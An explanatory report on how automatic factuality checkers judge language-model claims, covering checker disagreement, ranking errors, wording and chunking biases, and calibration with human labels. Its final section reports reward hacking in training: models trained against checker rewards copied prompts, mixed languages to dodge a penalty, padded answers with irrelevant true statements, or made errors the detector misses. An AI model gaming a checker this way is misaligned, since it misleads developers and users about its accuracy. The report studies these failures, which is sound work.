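Two checkers can disagree on many claims even when they report the same total. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, had a small language model write research briefs with citations and used two checkers to judge whether each cited source supported its claim. The checkers were HHEM-2.1-Open and an entailment model based on DeBERTa, which compared claims with sources in the manner of SummaC. Across 9,226 claims, HHEM accepted 52.1% and the DeBERTa model 51.2%, but they gave the same verdict on only 74.9%, with a kappa of 0.50. By these figures, HHEM alone accepted about 1,200 claims and the DeBERTa model alone about 1,120, so the disagreements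 almost canceled out.

Chaganti concludes from the similar totals that there was no systematic bias between the checkers. That holds for the claims as a whole but less well for parts of the experiment. The study varied how much of each source the writing model could see, and whether it received the papers that a human author had cited or papers found by a search:

| Sources | Characters shown | Supported, DeBERTa model | Supported, HHEM |
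|---|---|---|---|
| Papers cited by the human author | 400 | 36.7% | 41.9% |
| Papers cited by the human author | 1,500 | 58.0% | 64.5% |
| Papers found by search | 400 | 44.6% | 43.8% |
| Papers found by search | 1,500 | 58.1% | 60.7% |

With both checkers, the share of supported claims rises by 13 to 23 points when the language model sees more of a source. But at 1,500 characters, the two kinds of source score the same with the DeBERTa model and almost 4 points apart with HHEM. An effect of 20 points can remain when the checker changes, but a difference of a few points may disappear. Nobody compared either checker with human labels on these claims, so both totals could also be wrong.

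### How often the rankings are wrong

To test rankings, Godbole and Jia compared pairs of language models on eight datasets. They counted a pair as misjudged if the human labels showed a statistically significant difference and the checker's verdicts did not, or the other way around. On average, GPT-4-turbo misjudged 26% of the pairs and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B 20%, according to the text of the paper. (The detailed results for Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B average 23%.) Adding up those results gives 93 pairs:

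| | GPT-4-turbo | Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B |
|---|---|---|
| **47 pairs with a significant difference** | | |
| Difference found | 37 | 35 |
| Difference missed | 10 | 12 |
| Difference reversed | 0 | 0 |
| **46 pairs without a significant difference** | | |
| No difference found | 32 | 38 |
| Difference reported anyway | 14 | 8 |

The worse model never scored significantly better with either checker, so an error rate of 20% or 26% is less serious than it sounds. Some of these errors must also come from the strict cutoff for significance, since a small change in the verdicts can move a borderline pair across it.

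Other errors are more serious. The annotators found no significant differences among the six systems that summarized interviews. GPT-4-turbo gave one system an error rate of 6.3% and the other five rates between 11.2% and 12.7%, so the first looked significantly better than each of the others.

The detailed results contain one reversal, for MiniCheck-RBTA. On the MARCO answers, it gave error rates of 32.3% for Llama 2 70B and 26.2% for Mistral 7B, whereas the annotators found 3.6% and 8.4%. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B also put these two models in the wrong order, but the gap between its scores was too small to be significant. Regardless of significance, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B put 4 of the 15 pairs in the wrong order on MARCO and another 4 on ExpertQA.

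These tests used at most six language models per dataset, often with similar abilities, so the results apply mainly to comparisons between closely matched models, such as those near the top of Vectara's leaderboard.

### Copied wording and distant passages

Godbole and Jia found two kinds of checker error that affect some language models more than others, because the errors depend on how a model writes. Random errors would affect all models about equally.

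One possible error is to judge a claim by how closely its wording matches the source. Suppose the source reads "The company reported a loss of $3 million in 2022 and a profit of $5 million in 2023." The claim "The company reported a profit of $5 million in 2022" is wrong, even though every pair of neighboring words in it also occurs in the source. The source does support "The firm went from losing money to making it", which shares no pair of neighboring words with it.

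Godbole and Jia sorted claims by this kind of overlap and found that it influenced all five checkers. The checkers missed more unsupported claims when the wording was close to the source, and in summaries and long answers they caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the highest overlap. They rejected more supported claims when the wording was very different from the source.

A checker can distort a comparison between two equally accurate language models if its error rates depend on how they word their claims. Suppose 10% of each model's claims are unsupported. One model copies most of its wording from the source, and the checker accepts 98% of its supported claims but catches only 50% of its unsupported ones. The other model paraphrases, and the checker accepts 80% of its supported claims and catches 80% of its unsupported ones. The checker would then report error rates of 6.8%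 for the first model and 26% for the second.

In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) found that some checkers' scores changed more after edits that kept the facts the same than after edits that corrected an error. The most reliable checker they tested was a language model prompted to act as a judge, but it probably relied partly on its own knowledge instead of the source.

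The other bias affects checkers that cut long documents into chunks, as MiniCheck-FT5 does, and can therefore separate facts that support a claim only together. Godbole and Jia isolated this effect by running Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B twice on documents of more than 500 words, once with the whole document and once with chunks of about 500 words. Cutting up the documents reduced the share of accepted claims by 6 points on average. The loss of supported claims was largest on WiCE:

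| Dataset | Supported claims accepted, whole document | Supported claims accepted, chunks | Unsupported claims caught, whole document | Unsupported claims caught, chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE | 84.4% | 63.3% | 86.5% | 90.6% |
| RAGTruth, Yelp | 80.9% | 71.5% | 82.7% | 85.9% |
| TofuEval, interviews | 91.6% | 83.8% | 52.5% | 60.2% |
| RAGTruth, MARCO | 86.0% | 84.8% | 85.7% | 85.7% |

The chunked version catches more unsupported claims mainly because it rejects more claims of every kind. To confirm the cause, Godbole and Jia looked for claims that shared more wording with the whole document than with any one chunk. On 8 of 11 datasets, chunking changed more than 10% of the verdicts on these claims from supported to unsupported, while it changed less than 5% in the other direction on every dataset. A language model that connects information from different parts of a document, as readers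 often want, will therefore score worse than one that summarizes a single passage.

### Correcting the rates with human labels

A developer who has some human labels can try to remove the bias from the total. Godbole and Jia tested three methods with Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on RAGTruth. They adjusted the checker using one language model's labeled claims, then estimated the error rates of the other five, and repeated this for each of the six models. The first method solves for u with the checker's measured rates, as above. The second moves the threshold until the checker's total matches the human error rate on the labeled claims. The third chooses the threshold with the highest balanced accuracy.

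The table gives the average distance from the human error rate, in percentage points. For comparison, the last column shows how far off you would be if you ignored the checker and assumed that no model made any errors:

| Part of RAGTruth | No adjustment | Solving for u | Threshold that matches the human rate | Threshold with the best balanced accuracy | Assuming 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 | 14.8 | 7.4 |
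| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 | 7.6 |
| MARCO answers | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 | 4.8 |
| Texts based on Yelp data | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 | 19.3 | 16.4 |

Matching the human rate was the only method that helped on all four parts. It works by making the two kinds of mistake cancel out. On MARCO, assuming a rate of 0% would have been three times as accurate as using the unadjusted checker.

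Choosing the threshold with the best balanced accuracy made the totals less accurate on every part. Suppose 5% of the claims are unsupported. A threshold that accepts 75% of the supported claims and catches 90% of the unsupported ones has a balanced accuracy of 82.5% but gives an error rate of 28%. A threshold that accepts 97% of the supported claims and catches 50% of the unsupported ones has a balanced accuracy of 73.5% but gives an error rate of 5.4%.

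Solving for u often failed because some language models made too few errors to measure the true-negative rate. Only 0.8% of GPT-3.5's claims in the CNN/Daily Mail summaries were unsupported, and calibrating on those claims gave estimates that were off by 65.6 points on average. For example, suppose the labeled sample has five unsupported claims, and the checker accepts 98% of the supported ones and rejects 16% of another model's claims. The other model's corrected rate of unsupported claims is 37% if the checker caught two of the five, but 78% if it caught one.

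Godbole and Jia therefore advise against calibrating on the model with the lowest error rate. Calibrating on any of the four Llama and Mistral models instead reduced the error on the CNN/Daily Mail summaries to about 2 points. The correction still made the estimates for recent news worse, so it requires both enough errors in the sample and checker rates that are similar from one model to another.

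The safest approach is to label a random sample of claims from every language model in the comparison. Godbole and Jia recommend that anyone claiming that one model hallucinates less than another check the verdicts on both. The sample need not be large. If a model's true error rate is 20%, 200 correctly labeled claims give an estimate with a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points, without any automatic checker.

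### Training a model to get a better score

Developers also use checkers in training, rewarding a language model for responses that score well. This can reduce the true error rate, but the formula shows that the reported rate can also fall because the checker's own error rates change. Suppose 20% of a model's claims are unsupported, and the checker accepts 90% of the supported claims and flags 70% of the unsupported ones. It reports an error rate of 22%. If training teaches the model to write in a style for which the checker accepts 98% of supported claims and flags only 40% of unsupported ones, the reported rate falls to 9.6%, although the model makes as many errors as before. Any earlier calibration on human labels would no longer apply.

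Ramprasad and Wallace got higher scores from most of the checkers they tested just by adding sentences without content to the end of a summary.

Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control*, describe what happened when they trained a model for the insurance business with a reward based on HHEM. Each time they penalized an unwanted habit, another appeared:

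| Reward | What the model began to do |
|---|---|
| HHEM score | Copy the text of the prompt word for word |
| With a penalty for copied phrases | Mix Chinese and English, which got around the penalty |
| With a further penalty for mixing languages | Repeat the same sentence patterns |

A final penalty addressed the repetition. The finished 32-billion-parameter model had a hallucination rate of 0.6%, down from 2.8% for the model it started from, and its scores on general tests changed by less than two points. But Zhu and colleagues measured the 0.6% with HHEM, which had also supplied the training reward, so we don't know how much of the improvement a human reader would confirm. In a blind comparison on real business questions, a larger version of their model had a higher factuality rate than a competing model (92.5% against 89.6%). But the larger version had also received extensive insurance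 training, so the HHEM reward may have contributed little to its higher rate.

Rewards that count supported claims cause a different problem. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, trained Qwen3-8B with VeriScore as the reward and compared it with an all-or-nothing reward. For the latter, a language model reads the whole response together with retrieved web pages and gives 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. The researchers measured errors in long answers with a procedure like FActScore's, and general quality with AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges the answers:

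| Training | Unsupported claims in long answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 54.7 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.2 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 37.5% | 53.9 |

Using VeriScore as the reward reduced errors, but the answers became vaguer or included true statements irrelevant to the question. Jiang and colleagues had deliberately produced the same kind of padding to exploit FActScore. The all-or-nothing reward gives no extra credit for such statements. With it, the number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. This reward can be exploited too. When Chen and colleagues let the model drift too far from its original behavior, it learned to give very short answers with little information.

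Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *HARPO*, tried to protect writing quality by rewarding it directly, but only in responses that their own detector classified as free of hallucinations. Qwen3-4B's hallucination rate on a set of questions fell from 3.29% to 1.02%, and its creative writing score rose from 16.95% to 27.54%. The same detector provided the reward and measured the hallucination rate. Among RAGTruth's answers to questions, it caught only 65% of those with hallucinations, so the model could have lowered its rate partly by making more of the errors that the detector misses. The paper's results labelled "HHEM" use Vectara's articles and the researchers' own detector, not Vectara's model.
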